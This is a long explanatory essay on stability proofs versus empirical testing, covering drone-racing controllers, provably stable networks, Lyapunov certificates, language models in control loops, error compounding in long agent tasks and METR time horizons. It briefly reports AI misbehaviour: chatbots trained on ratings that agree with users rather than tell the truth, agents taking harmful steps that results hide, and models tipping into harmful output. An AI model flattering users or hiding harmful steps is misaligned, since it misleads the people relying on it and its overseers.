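| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no completed laps, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no completed laps, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when the model was nearly right, but it crashed the real drone immediately after launch. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust all the time, leaving none for corrections. In earlier work, engineers got the same method to succeed on every real flight by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver, but the lap time rose to 6.12 seconds.

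Song and colleagues investigated why the learned controller outperformed optimal control. They first trained a network to follow the fastest trajectory, the same goal used in trajectory tracking. It followed the trajectory less accurately than optimal control did, and both failed on the realistic model. When they instead trained a network to make progress through the gates, it passed every gate on both models, even without variation in the training simulator. They concluded that reinforcement learning has the advantage because it can optimise the real objective, not because it is better at optimising. Optimal control needs a simpler substitute, such as staying near a planned trajectory, and following the plan exactly is a poor goal once the plan is unrealistic.

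This is good evidence for the defenders, since the controller without a proof was more robust. However, neither optimal controller came with a proof for the real drone, so the race did not compare proofs with tests. The network also learned in a simulator built from equations, and it still failed on 15% of real flights.

Optimal control has since caught up. In 2024 a team that included Romero and Davide Scaramuzza, another of the same researchers, published an improved contouring controller called MPCC++. They reported lap times similar to those of the best learned controllers, with no gate collisions. MPCC++ treats the gates as hard limits on where the drone may fly, so the objective is free to reward progress. This fits Song and colleagues' explanation. MPCC++ is also partly statistical, because it includes a correction to the equations learned from flight data and the team tuned its settings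 automatically using measured lap times.

### Networks that are stable by construction

One way to prove that a learned system is stable is to restrict the network so that it is stable for any parameter values. Training can then fit the parameters to the data without invalidating the proof.

In 2019 Gaurav Manek and Zico Kolter built a stability guarantee into networks that learn the equations of a system. One network outputs a rate of change for each state, and another outputs a Lyapunov function. Wherever the rate would not make the function fall fast enough, a formula corrects the rate. Every trajectory of the learned system therefore converges exponentially to the origin.

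Jaffe and colleagues build the guarantee into the form of the equations. Their learned system is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \big(-P^{\top}P + Q - Q^{\top} - \alpha I\big)(x - x^*)$$

where $x^*$ is the equilibrium, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, $I$ is the identity matrix, and neural networks calculate the matrices $P$ and $Q$ from the state. The squared distance to $x^*$ serves as a Lyapunov function. The part $Q - Q^{\top}$ only turns the state around the equilibrium and does not affect the distance, while $-P^{\top}P$ can only reduce it. The remaining term makes the distance shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. The two-line example above is the case with $P = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. Jaffe and colleagues also prove that such a system is contracting under a suitable measure of distance, and add a learned change of coordinates so that the model can fit trajectories that overshoot before settling.

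They trained it on handwritten curves, simulated pendulums with up to eight links, and a difficult standard test function. It reproduced the trajectories more accurately than three earlier methods in all eight comparisons, although its error on the largest pendulum was only slightly lower than the next best method's (0.44 versus 0.45).

This restriction prevents the model from representing the double well or the Lorenz attractor, because a globally contracting system has only one equilibrium. The proof applies to the learned equations, not to the system that produced the data. A network trained on data from an unstable machine would still produce a stable model, which would be wrong. This matters less when the learned equations are a motion plan for a robot arm, because the aim is for the plan itself to converge.

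The same idea works for classifiers, which have no trajectories. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, explain how to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If the classifier's highest score exceeds the next highest by $m$, its answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

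$$\frac{m}{2L}$$

The easiest way to bound $L$ for an ordinary network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result is usually far larger than the true value. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which makes the certified distance tiny. Designers therefore build each layer so that it never stretches distances, which keeps the bound at 1 however many layers there are.

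### Learned answers that a computer checks

Another approach is to train a network freely and prove something about it afterwards. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function for the machine it controls:

1. They choose a box of states around the target and search it for counterexamples, which are states from which $V$ fails to fall or the machine leaves the box. Each one they find goes into the training data.
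2. When the search finds no more, they run a verifier. It splits the box into small pieces and calculates bounds that hold for every state in each piece.
3. The verifier has to confirm that every state with $V$ below a limit $\rho$ moves to another state in the box where $V$ is lower by at least a fixed fraction. Repeated runs find the largest $\rho$ that passes.

The certified region is the set of states in the box where $V$ is below $\rho$. Step 1 can miss a counterexample because it tests only finitely many states, whereas the verifier also covers the infinitely many untested ones.

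Yang and colleagues certified controllers for a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly and for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They also certified a controller for a version of the drone that senses the ground with six laser rays and has to estimate the rest of its state. They report that this was the first such proof for a neural controller that cannot measure the full state. Checking took 33 seconds for the pendulum, about an hour for the drone, and almost nine hours for the drone with lasers. All the proofs assume that the model is exact and only the starting state is uncertain.

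In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023; published in *Automatica* in 2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues try to certify as much of the basin of attraction as possible. They use Vladimir Zubov's equation, whose solution is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the basin. For $dx/dt = -x + x^3$, which settles at 0 from anywhere between −1 and 1, one such solution is $x^2$. For harder systems, they train a small network to solve the equation approximately, then check the result with a program called dReal.

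On a standard two-variable oscillator, they certified 95.6% of the basin, compared with 94.2% for the usual polynomial method. On a harder version, the figures were 85.1% and 70.9%. The check limits how much can be certified. In theory the certified region could extend to level 1, but on the harder version dReal could confirm the network only up to 0.64. Learning is not always necessary, though. For a pendulum with a simple linear controller and no limit on the motor, dReal used a quadratic function to prove stability from every starting state within a millisecond. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, likewise found that quadratic functions can do surprisingly well for designing a controller.

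Alfarano and colleagues trained a transformer to produce a formula for a Lyapunov function from a system's equations. Nobody can solve enough hard examples to train on, so they picked a function $V$ at random and then built a system for which $V$ is a Lyapunov function. They did this by combining motion that lowers $V$ with motion that leaves it unchanged. In the two-line example, $(-x, -y)$ lowers $V$ and $(y, -x)$ circles at constant $V$.

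The transformer solved 99% of held-out problems of this kind, but only 73% of polynomial systems made by picking equations at random and then solving them with existing software. Adding 300 solved examples of a related, easier problem to the million in the training set raised the 73% to 83%. On random polynomial systems with two to five equations, the transformer found Lyapunov functions for 10.1%, compared with 2.1% for the best existing tool. Nobody knows how many of those systems have a Lyapunov function, so the remaining 90% can't all be counted as failures. In a separate test, the transformer solved 84% of a set of problems, while 25 master's students taking a course on the subject solved 9%.

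The transformer is not guaranteed to produce a correct formula. That guarantee is unnecessary because the check rejects wrong formulas, and a correct formula is a proof regardless of how it was produced.

| Work | What is learned | Variables | Region certified | Model assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | The system's equations | 2–16 | All states | None in advance, but the data must come from a contracting system |
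| Yang and colleagues | Controller, Lyapunov function and state estimator | Up to 6, or 8 including errors in the estimated state | Part of a chosen box | Exact equations |
| Liu, Meng and colleagues | Lyapunov function | 2–20 | Part of the basin of attraction | Exact equations |
| Alfarano and colleagues | Proposals for a Lyapunov function | Up to 5, or 3 if not polynomial | All states for polynomial systems, otherwise a ball around the equilibrium | Exact equations |

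Premise 3 of the critics' argument is therefore false as a general claim. These networks get their parameters statistically, just as other networks do, and engineers have still proved that systems containing them are stable.

But the critics can fairly reply that the systems are very small. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 pieces with two variables, a million with six and $10^{20}$ with twenty. Verifiers use more efficient methods than this, but Yang and colleagues still name the number of variables as a main obstacle. Most of the certificates require equations for the surroundings as well as the network, and nobody has such equations for a busy street seen through a camera.

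### Language models in the control loop

Engineers have begun to connect language models to physical machines, usually to choose goals or settings for an ordinary controller. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) prove theorems about what such a system can tolerate. Their AI agent may adjust a controller's parameters, switch between controllers, rearrange its own workflow and revise its goals while the machine is running.

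Switching is risky even when every controller is stable. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and a switch can raise the value that matters next, so an agent that switches too often can keep pushing the machine away from its target. Eslami and Yu prove that the system converges exponentially if

$$\gamma > L_\theta\rho + L_d\eta + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c}$$

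The left side is the rate at which the Lyapunov functions fall while the agent changes nothing. The terms on the right are the amounts by which adjusting parameters, revising goals, delay, switching controllers and rearranging the workflow can each reduce that rate. In the last two terms, $\tau$ is the average time between changes and $\nu$ is the largest factor by which a change can raise the Lyapunov function.

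Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 per second and a switch can at most double the function. If the agent only switches controllers, it must wait 0.7 seconds on average between switches. If adjustments and delays use 0.8 of the budget, it must wait 3.5 seconds on average. In a simulation with two variables, the theory required an average wait of 1.3 seconds, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds.

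The theorem assumes a Lyapunov function for every configuration the agent can choose, and known limits on how fast it adapts and how long it takes. Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits from outside, for example by refusing to switch again too soon. But an agent that designs new controllers as it runs would need a new Lyapunov function for each one. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the bounds may be hard to verify for language models, and they leave out errors in interpreting instructions. Their simulations use simple switching rules and no language model.

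The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) recommends using a language model only as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with a stability certificate runs the machine. Control engineers already know how to handle some of the resulting problems, because a slow answer from the model acts like a network delay and a failed call acts like a lost message. When a call fails, the controller keeps its previous settings.

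Du and Chan treat a language model's plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's large errors are rare enough, the whole system should stay near its target. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and say the field's main theoretical gap is the lack of stability proofs for such systems.

The template needs a bound on how often the language model makes a large error. The obvious way to get one is to test the model, but a bound from testing is a statistical guarantee, which can fail when situations differ from those tested. Rare errors also add up, since a model that is called every minute and makes a large error on one call in a thousand will make about ten such errors a week.

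Stability also means only that the machine settles at the target it receives. If the language model outputs the wrong target, a certified controller will still take the machine there unless a separate safety filter blocks the command.

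## Whether language models go astray on long tasks

A language model writing a long answer is also in a feedback loop, because it computes each token from all the earlier ones. A mistake therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Like a transformer that forecasts from its own predictions, the model is a dynamical system. Its state is the text so far, and a mistake perturbs that state. The model can work for a long time if the effects of mistakes die out, but it will sooner or later go astray if they persist.

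### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is the best-known advocate of the pessimistic view. At a debate in New York in March 2023, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A model is autoregressive if it generates its output one token at a time, each from those before it. Suppose that every token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others, and that nothing can repair an error. The probability that all $n$ tokens are right is then

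$$(1-e)^n$$

At $e = 1\%$ this falls to half after about 69 tokens, and at $e = 0.1\%$ after about 693, roughly a page of text.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026) lists them in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

The formula also needs a definition of an error. Most sentences have many acceptable wordings, so *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as a success if its distance from a reference answer is within a chosen tolerance. For a computer program, the distance can be the number of failed tests, so an odd variable name does not count as an error.

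*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) drops the constant error rate. It separates $k$ key tokens, where a mistake matters and is fairly likely, from the rest, where mistakes are much rarer. The probability of success becomes

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 50 of 1,000 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1%, while the others go wrong once in 100,000, the probability of success is 60%. It would be 0.004% if every token had an error rate of 1%. But if each new page adds as many key tokens as the last, the probability of success still falls exponentially with length, though more slowly.

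LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, but for the same average error rate, an agent can succeed more often if its errors cluster. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the formula to explain failures on puzzles and treats it as an upper limit on the success rate, on the grounds that one error makes the next more likely. Suppose an agent misreads its task in one run out of ten and then gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average error rate is 10% per step, for which the formula predicts 0.003% success over 100 steps, but it succeeds 90% of the time.

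More recently, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun makes a different criticism, that a pure language model produces its answer without searching for one that meets a goal. He wants systems that plan with a learned model of the world. Those systems would also learn from data, so he is criticizing one type of statistical system, not the statistical approach itself.

### Mistakes that can be repaired

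The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to LeCun in 2023 that language models often correct themselves partway through an answer. A model can write a wrong result, check it and replace it, so the probability of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer.

A subtler version of the argument does not assume that errors are beyond repair. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the model's writing and human writing. A typical text of $n$ tokens from the model is then about $e^{nD}$ times less probable as human writing than as the model's own. With $D = 0.01$ and 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 22,000. As the text gets longer, the model has fewer examples in its training data to follow. But a text that no human would have written can still be correct. Training data also contain many small mistakes followed by sound text, from which a model can learn to recover. On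 this view, models should have most trouble with work that people usually correct before publishing.

Miranda proposes a model in which the system moves between two conditions, on course and off course. At each step it leaves the course with probability $e$ and returns with probability $r$. In the long run, it is on course for a share

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

of the time. At $e = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$ the share is 91%, however long the text. Miranda suggests fitting this model and LeCun's formula to the success rates of systems that work with a verifier, such as a program that checks proofs, but reports no results.

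*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third condition, permanent failure, which an uncorrected error can cause. Suppose an error arises with probability 1% per step, and an uncorrected error becomes fatal with probability 1% per step. If the agent never repairs errors, half its runs fail within about 170 steps. If it repairs an uncorrected error with probability 10% per step, half fail within about 830 steps. The probability of success still declines exponentially in the end, as in LeCun's formula, but the repair rate largely determines how soon.

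Agents seem to be poor at correcting their mistakes without help. The same work reviews 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks with software tools, an unusual tool call raised the rate of deviation at the next call by 22.7 percentage points, with the model and the task held fixed. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, every model had some runs that broke down, and a full context window was not the cause. Much of the other evidence is observational, so the difficulty of a task could explain both the first error and the next one.

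### A running total

A controlled experiment can separate these effects. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) devised a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

They first tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

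Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, either because the conversation had grown longer or because it now contained mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but did worse the more errors it contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that making models larger did not remove it.

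Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning rewards success rather than likely continuations. Another is that these models' earlier reasoning is deleted between turns, so they reason afresh each turn.

Self-conditioning does not itself reduce the chance of a flawless run, because such a run contains no mistakes for the model to imitate. When mistakes can be repaired, it makes repairing them harder.

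Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps. Large models that had to answer directly, without reasoning in writing first, could add no more than six. If every token carried the same risk of error, models that reason in writing would fail more often, because they produce many more tokens.

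Other experiments disagree about how accuracy declines as tasks get longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks accuracy drops sharply beyond a certain length, because earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on several tasks, including the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models received the algorithm, and the disk labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. The results fitted an accumulation of small random errors better than a breakdown of reasoning.

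### A million moves without a mistake

If small random errors are the cause, engineers can correct them with redundancy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. An error rate of one in a thousand would make failure practically certain. The system kept errors out in three ways:

1. It gave each move to a separate call of the language model.
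2. It sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first one to get $k$ votes ahead.
3. It discarded answers with warning signs of unreliability.

The effect of the voting is easy to calculate. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the right move wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

At $p = 99\%$, the chance of a perfect solution is about 34% with $k = 3$ and about 99% with $k = 4$, which takes about four votes per move on average. So a system can work reliably for a million steps even though its component is wrong 1% of the time.

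This calculation assumes independent votes. If the model misjudges a particular position more than half the time, voting makes the wrong move more likely. With 60% of votes wrong and $k = 4$, the wrong move wins about 84% of the time. Sinha and colleagues also found only marginal gains from majority voting on their task. Isolating each move has another drawback, related to what *LEAD* (2026) calls the "no-recovery bottleneck". A model that sees only the current position cannot be misled by earlier mistakes, but it has no record that would let it notice them.

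The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into steps with one right answer each, and a short conventional program solves it perfectly. The demonstration shows that a system built from language models need not fail on long tasks, but most work does not divide into such steps.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses less artificial tasks, mainly in software. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to an AI agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time, rather than the agent's own, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

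Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's early data. An agent has a constant rate of failure for every minute that a human would need, so its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It implies that the 80% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds four times in five, is always 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

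The measured ratios are lower. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

in which $k = 1$ is the constant rate and a smaller $k$ means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table compares the curves with METR's measurements on its older set of tasks. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are those that tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, sets side by side.

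| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| METR's curve with its average slope | | | 0.20 |
| Hamilton's curve with $k = 0.6$ | | | 0.15 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

An agent can have a low ratio without becoming steadier as it works. Suppose its failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate appears to fall with length because most of the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

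METR's method can lower the ratio too. It fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, with two parameters, a horizon and a slope. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A few failures on short tasks flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon, while a few successes on long tasks lengthen the 50% horizon. Few long tasks constrain the curve. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the older set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

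Ord is still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because Hamilton's fit gave it much the same $k$ as other models, and he suspects noise. Uncertainty about the shape of the curve matters most at high reliability. Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's type of curve, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

Horizons have since grown much longer. On a newer set of tasks, METR put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In May it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it does not test every new model.

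These long horizons depend on written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, has a 50% horizon of only about 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. That estimate comes from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

### The cost of fewer errors

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that language models cannot become reliable enough for science at any affordable cost. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its developers use more parameters, data or computation. If $N$ is the amount of a resource, the loss is proportional to

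$$N^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1, cutting the loss to a tenth takes ten billion times as much of the resource. At 0.05, the figure for computation, it takes $10^{20}$ times as much. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples and which scientists already consider slow, has an exponent of 0.5 and needs only 100 times as much.

One reply is that a small reduction in errors can be worth a lot. Under LeCun's own assumptions, Sinha and colleagues calculate that a system with accuracy $p$ per step reaches a success rate $s$ at a length of

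$$\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long.

This does not fully answer Coveney and Succi, because they say cutting errors to a tenth would take too many resources. At an exponent of 0.1, even halving errors would take about a thousand times the resources. But METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. If halving the loss had been the only way to double horizons, resources would have had to grow a thousandfold every seven months, far faster than they did. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as reinforcement learning, written reasoning or tools.

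The weakest step in the argument is the one from loss to error. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that the two are not equivalent, since a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often has no consequences. They still doubt that reasoning models and agents will avoid the problem, because these contain language models. Success on software tasks also does not establish the numerical accuracy they want for science.

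### Success rates and stability

If runs of 100,000 tokens succeed half the time, LeCun's formula implies an error rate of about one in 144,000 tokens. Either harmful mistakes are that rare or the system repairs most of them. Both cases can produce the same success rate in undisturbed tests, but they have opposite implications for stability. If someone puts a wrong figure in an agent's notes, an agent that rarely makes mistakes but cannot recover from them may soon fail, while one that often makes mistakes and recovers may carry on.

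Testing stability therefore requires a deliberate disturbance. Sinha and colleagues changed the models' state by giving them false histories, which the reasoning models tolerated but the others did not. Their experiment covered wrong totals in a simple task, not misleading web pages, altered tools or changes to the model's parameters.

High reliability also takes many tests to establish. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row on independently chosen tasks. Repeating a few long tasks many times does not provide the same evidence. An agent can also complete a task but take harmful steps that the result does not show, as happened in incidents in 2026.

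### Language models as dynamical systems

The physicists Coveney and Succi try to predict instability from a model's internal workings. They use a differential equation to describe how a signal passes through a transformer's layers, and argue that the fluctuations that help a model learn also make errors accumulate. Their equation has no term for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, and they concede that the outcome depends heavily on details.

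In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) derive a formula, based on attention, for when a model switches from good output to bad, for example from saying that the Earth is round to saying that it is flat. They represent good output by the vector $B$, bad output by the vector $D$, and each item in the conversation so far by a vector $P_i$.

Attention combines the conversation into a weighted average, the context vector. The next output is good if this vector has a larger dot product with $B$ than with $D$. Each good output then joins the conversation and shifts the average towards $B$. That is harmless if $B\cdot B$ is larger than $B\cdot D$. If $B\cdot D$ is larger, every good output brings a bad one closer, and the switch comes after

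$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

good outputs, rounded up, where $T$ is a constant set by the model's design. A negative result means that the switch is immediate.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with two-dimensional vectors: $(0.4, -0.3)$ for the user's question, $(0.8, 0)$ for $B$ and $(0.9, 0.5)$ for $D$. The question appears twice, with two other items in between. If each of those items is $(0.2, 0.2)$, which is closer to $D$, the formula with $T = 1$ gives 0.14, so the output turns bad after one good item. If each is $(-0.2, -0.2)$, the formula gives 3.3, so the output turns bad after four good items. Vectors of equal length cannot produce a delayed switch, because $B\cdot D$ cannot then exceed $B\cdot B$.

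They tested the formula on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2, in 18 combinations of model and prompt. It correctly predicted whether bad output would appear in 16 of them. Both failures involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the words resemble the bad content but the sentence is good. However, most of the switches were immediate, and predicting an immediate switch every time would have been right in 13 cases, so the formula's lead of three cases could easily be luck.

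For larger models, the evidence is indirect. Johnson and Huo cite a study in which 53% of ChatGPT-4o's 1,200 responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content. They find the pattern of those responses compatible with their formula, but they could not calculate the formula's predictions because they had no access to the model's internal vectors.

The journal *Patterns* published the work on 8 October 2026. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, objects that the work reduces a huge system to one tiny component, "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He says the simplified model cannot represent safety training. He adds that the tests used only old, basic models and that the results do not significantly support the conclusions. Johnson replies that the tested models have the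 same mechanical design as the most advanced ones.

The formula's predictions depend on the vectors that training produces, so a shared architecture is not enough to show that they carry over from one model to another. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could move $B$ and $D$ so far apart that good output becomes a permanent attractor for a given subject, although they expect new subjects or hostile prompts to bring the danger back. To test the formula on a current assistant, researchers would have to measure the assistant's vectors, predict when it will switch, and then run the conversations.

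## Whether capable systems need guarantees

Engineers built language models by scaling up whatever scored well on tests, without waiting for equations that predict when a model will fail. According to the strong form of the defenders' thesis, they were right to do so, because demanding guarantees would have steered them towards systems simple enough to prove things about.

### The case from history

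The best-known historical argument for this view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in several fields. Building human knowledge into programs helps at first and then stops helping, and general methods that can use far more computation eventually overtake those programs.

A chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded in the same way, using search and learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving.

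Sutton's argument extends easily to proofs, though he does not discuss them. Proving something about a system and its surroundings requires a compact description of both. Sutton thinks the contents of minds, and the world they deal with, are endlessly complex. If he is right, any system that has to fit a compact description will perform worse than one that doesn't. In Gilpin's forecasting experiment, the advantage of built-in structure faded as data accumulated, which is consistent with Sutton's view.

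The history is limited as an argument against guarantees for two reasons. First, all of Sutton's examples have a clear score and failures that do little harm, such as a lost game of chess. Second, methods that rely on computation can come with proofs. For example, a chess program that searches every line to a fixed depth provably finds the best move at that depth according to its own scoring rule. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are structural priors.

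At a symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that researchers who use statistical models consider it a success to approximate "unanalyzed data" without understanding it. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig replies that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. Simple rules can be memorable but wrong. Across a trillion words of English, "I before E" is right 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%.

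One of Norvig's examples supports the strong thesis. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can be certain of identifying every context-free language (a class defined by one standard type of grammar) from example sentences alone. Chomsky and others took this as a sign that much of language must be innate. But the problem looked impossible because Gold required the learner to be certain. In 1969 J. J. Horning showed that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars of the same type to within an arbitrarily small error.

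Norvig also draws on the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described two cultures in statistics. One assumes a simple model of nature and estimates its parameters. The other fits whatever complex function predicts well and makes no claim that nature works that way. Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions are about the model rather than about nature. Norvig remembers James Martin, who led the Viking missions to Mars, saying that his job was to land on the geologists' model of Mars. Stability proofs have the same weakness because they apply to a model, which may differ from the real system.

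Another of Norvig's examples supports the critics. When the nine justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. A table of the number of handshakes for zero to nine justices is as accurate as the formula $n(n-1)/2$, but if Congress adds a tenth justice, only the formula gives the answer.

### Three kinds of rigor

Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three kinds of rigor that can help sort these arguments: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (scientific understanding), and operational (building systems that perform reliably). Operational rigor rests on theory in aeronautics, but Nguyen argues that it "substitutes" for theory in current AI, where developers measure a system on a benchmark, keep the changes that raise the score, and repeat. This kind of iteration isn't possible in medicine, for practical and ethical reasons.

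This loop explains how capability can advance faster than understanding, but it also makes the tests less reliable. Once developers optimise for a benchmark, systems can learn to exploit it, as when chatbots trained on people's ratings learn to agree with users instead of telling the truth. Training data may also contain the test questions, and a model can score well for the wrong reason, like the network that sorted digits by colour.

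Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that testing has driven progress and expects it to remain the main route to more general systems. But he thinks alignment (making systems pursue the aims people intend) depends more on conceptual and epistemic rigor than on testing, because alignment also concerns what a system must never do, and a benchmark samples a system's behavior only in cases the benchmark's designers thought of. This rigor includes an account of whether a system keeps its intended objectives outside the conditions of its training.

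In *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*, the mathematician Peter Grindrod calls systems built on empiricism alone "effective yet difficult to justify when things go wrong", and wants provable results and performance bounds at the core of AI. His precedents, such as public-key cryptography and modern control theory, come from fields where people can state the required property exactly, but he does not show that such a property can be stated exactly for a general assistant.

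### Training at the edge of stability

The training of neural networks provides a rare case in which researchers can compare a stability condition directly with what works. Gradient descent moves each parameter downhill by the slope of the loss times a step size $\eta$. If the loss is $\tfrac12 a x^2$, where $a$ is its curvature, each step gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta a)\,x_t$$

The process diverges when the curvature $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a curvature of 20 and a step size of 0.09, every step multiplies the error by −0.8, so the error shrinks toward zero. With a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times as large.

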